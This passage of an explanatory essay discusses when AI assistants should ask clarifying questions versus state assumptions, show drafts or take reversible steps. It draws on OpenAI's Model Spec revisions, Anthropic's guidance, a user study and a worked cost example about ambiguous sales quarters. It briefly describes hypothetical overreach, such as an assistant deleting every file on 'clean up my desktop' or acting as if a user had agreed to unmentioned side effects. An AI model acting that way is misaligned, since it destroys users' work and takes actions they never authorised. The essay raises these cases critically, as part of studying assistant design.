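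The study's data could help fix the training, which omits details at random. The data include hundreds of first requests for photographs that already have full descriptions, so researchers could measure how often people leave out each kind of detail, then hide details at those rates. If an assistant trained this way asked different questions and recovered more of the missing details from new users, the random omissions had been limiting the earlier assistant.

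### What developers tell their models to do

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid such mistakes, the assistant was to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". But according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, agents should fill in missing details themselves rather than ask about everything, while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

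OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model should try to cover every reading of an ambiguous question. It should also seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

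The new version also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user seems likely to regret an angry email, the model may point this out, but shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision. The same should apply to what a user leaves out. If a request doesn't mention the ceiling, an assistant can only guess whether the user would accept damage to it, and shouldn't act as if the user had agreed.

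OpenAI's Model Spec has a new subsection on how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to infer what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This context could give an assistant some of the shared history that friends rely on when they say "the usual way". Mowshowitz adds that the model shouldn't overgeneralize from this history or let it override the details of a request.

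Users can also now override the rule that the model must control side effects, which they couldn't do before. Mowshowitz regrets this change. But users have to override the rule explicitly, so if they don't mention side effects, the model doesn't have permission to cause them.

Mowshowitz contrasts these rules with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. Under the constitution, whether to ask should depend more on what a thoughtful helper would do than on a rule. The two approaches may differ less for unclear requests, since phrases like "as needed" in the rules also leave the decision to the model's judgment.

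Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, includes sections on what to do if the model ends its turn before the work is done and on rules for which steps need approval. These two goals can conflict, because an agent that stops to ask a question also ends its turn early. Telling the agent to keep going may prevent some useful questions as well as needless pauses.

OpenAI's guidance doesn't settle how uncertain a model should be before it asks. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are too clear-cut to help with difficult cases. The value-of-information formula could supply a threshold, but only with good estimates of what users leave out and how bad each mistake would be.

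### Assuming, drafting and taking reversible steps

Suppose a user asks for a summary of last quarter's sales, and the assistant can't tell whether they mean the calendar quarter or the company's financial quarter. It can first look for clues in earlier reports, which takes none of the user's time. If that doesn't settle it, the assistant can ask, or it can choose one meaning and go ahead.

Suppose the assistant guesses correctly which summary the user wants 90% of the time. Answering a question takes the user one minute, correcting a wrong summary takes five, and a wrong summary that goes unnoticed loses them an hour later. If users always notice wrong summaries, going ahead without asking loses them half a minute on average, so it is better than asking. If they notice only half of them, it loses them 3.25 minutes on average, and asking is better.

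Now suppose the assistant writes at the top, "I used July to September, not the financial quarter that ended in August." If 90% of users then notice a wrong guess, the average time lost drops to 1.05 minutes, about the same as with asking. The choice between asking and guessing therefore depends heavily on whether the user will catch a mistake. Egocentric users may often miss one, because someone who has only one quarter in mind has no reason to check which one the summary covers. A stated assumption shows them the other possibility, as long as it is easy to see and isn't in a list of 20 assumptions.

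An assistant has to notice a gap in a request before it can state an assumption about it. Showing a draft can help even if the assistant hasn't noticed the gap, because the user may spot a problem that neither had thought of. M R and colleagues couldn't test whether drafts help undecided users, because their participants had a fixed photograph to match.

Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* (2026) argues that giving an agent a rough goal and correcting its drafts can take more work than it seems, because someone has to review each version, explain what was wrong and look for the next gap. Writing a full specification first also takes a lot of work, so the most efficient approach is usually somewhere in between. This argument is about software, where a wrong assumption can be hard to find in a large amount of code. Checking a draft of a picture or a one-page summary takes seconds, which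 strengthens the case for drafting first.

Taking reversible steps first protects against mistakes that the assistant didn't foresee. The assistant can save an email as a draft, work on a copy of a spreadsheet, or move files instead of deleting them, as with the data folder. But some useful steps can't be undone, and the 2025 Model Spec says that sending an email may be impossible to reverse. Undoing a step also gets harder once other work depends on it. If the assistant has built ten charts on the wrong quarter, restoring the original spreadsheet doesn't recover the time spent on them.

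The assistant can also combine these approaches. It could ask which quarter the user means and collect the figures for both while it waits. If the user doesn't reply, it could deliver two clearly labeled summaries. This would take more computing but little more of the user's attention, and it would follow OpenAI's advice to cover every reading.

### When the answer is unclear too

The person who answers a clarifying question is the same person who left out the detail, and they may leave out something again. If an assistant asks, "Which spreadsheet do you mean?", the user may reply, "The one from this morning", which doesn't help if the assistant doesn't know what they did this morning. The simulated users in M R and colleagues' training couldn't make this mistake, because they took their answers from a written description.

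Naming the options in a question can help. "Do you mean the budget or the forecast?" shows the user that the assistant can see both files. When people could see two flying bats, they almost always said which one they meant, so a user who can see both options will probably answer clearly. But the right answer may not be among the options. M R and colleagues' trained assistant seems to have asked fewer yes-or-no questions than the untrained one and received fewer hedged or speculative answers. An assistant may therefore do better to ask open questions while it is still finding out what matters, and to name options once it has narrowed the choice.

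No wording helps if the assistant is too confident to ask. M R and colleagues avoided this problem in their human study by making the assistant ask at every turn and letting the person stop it. That is reasonable for a picture that takes a few minutes to get right, but would be tiresome for a quick question such as what time it is in Tokyo.

Developers could require the assistant to get confirmation before actions that are hard to undo, however sure it is. This rule would catch some confident mistakes because it doesn't depend on the assistant's estimate of whether it needs to ask. The confirmation message should mention whatever the user may have taken for granted. Many people would click yes on "Delete 212 files?", but "Delete 212 files, including the original recordings?" gives them a reason to stop.
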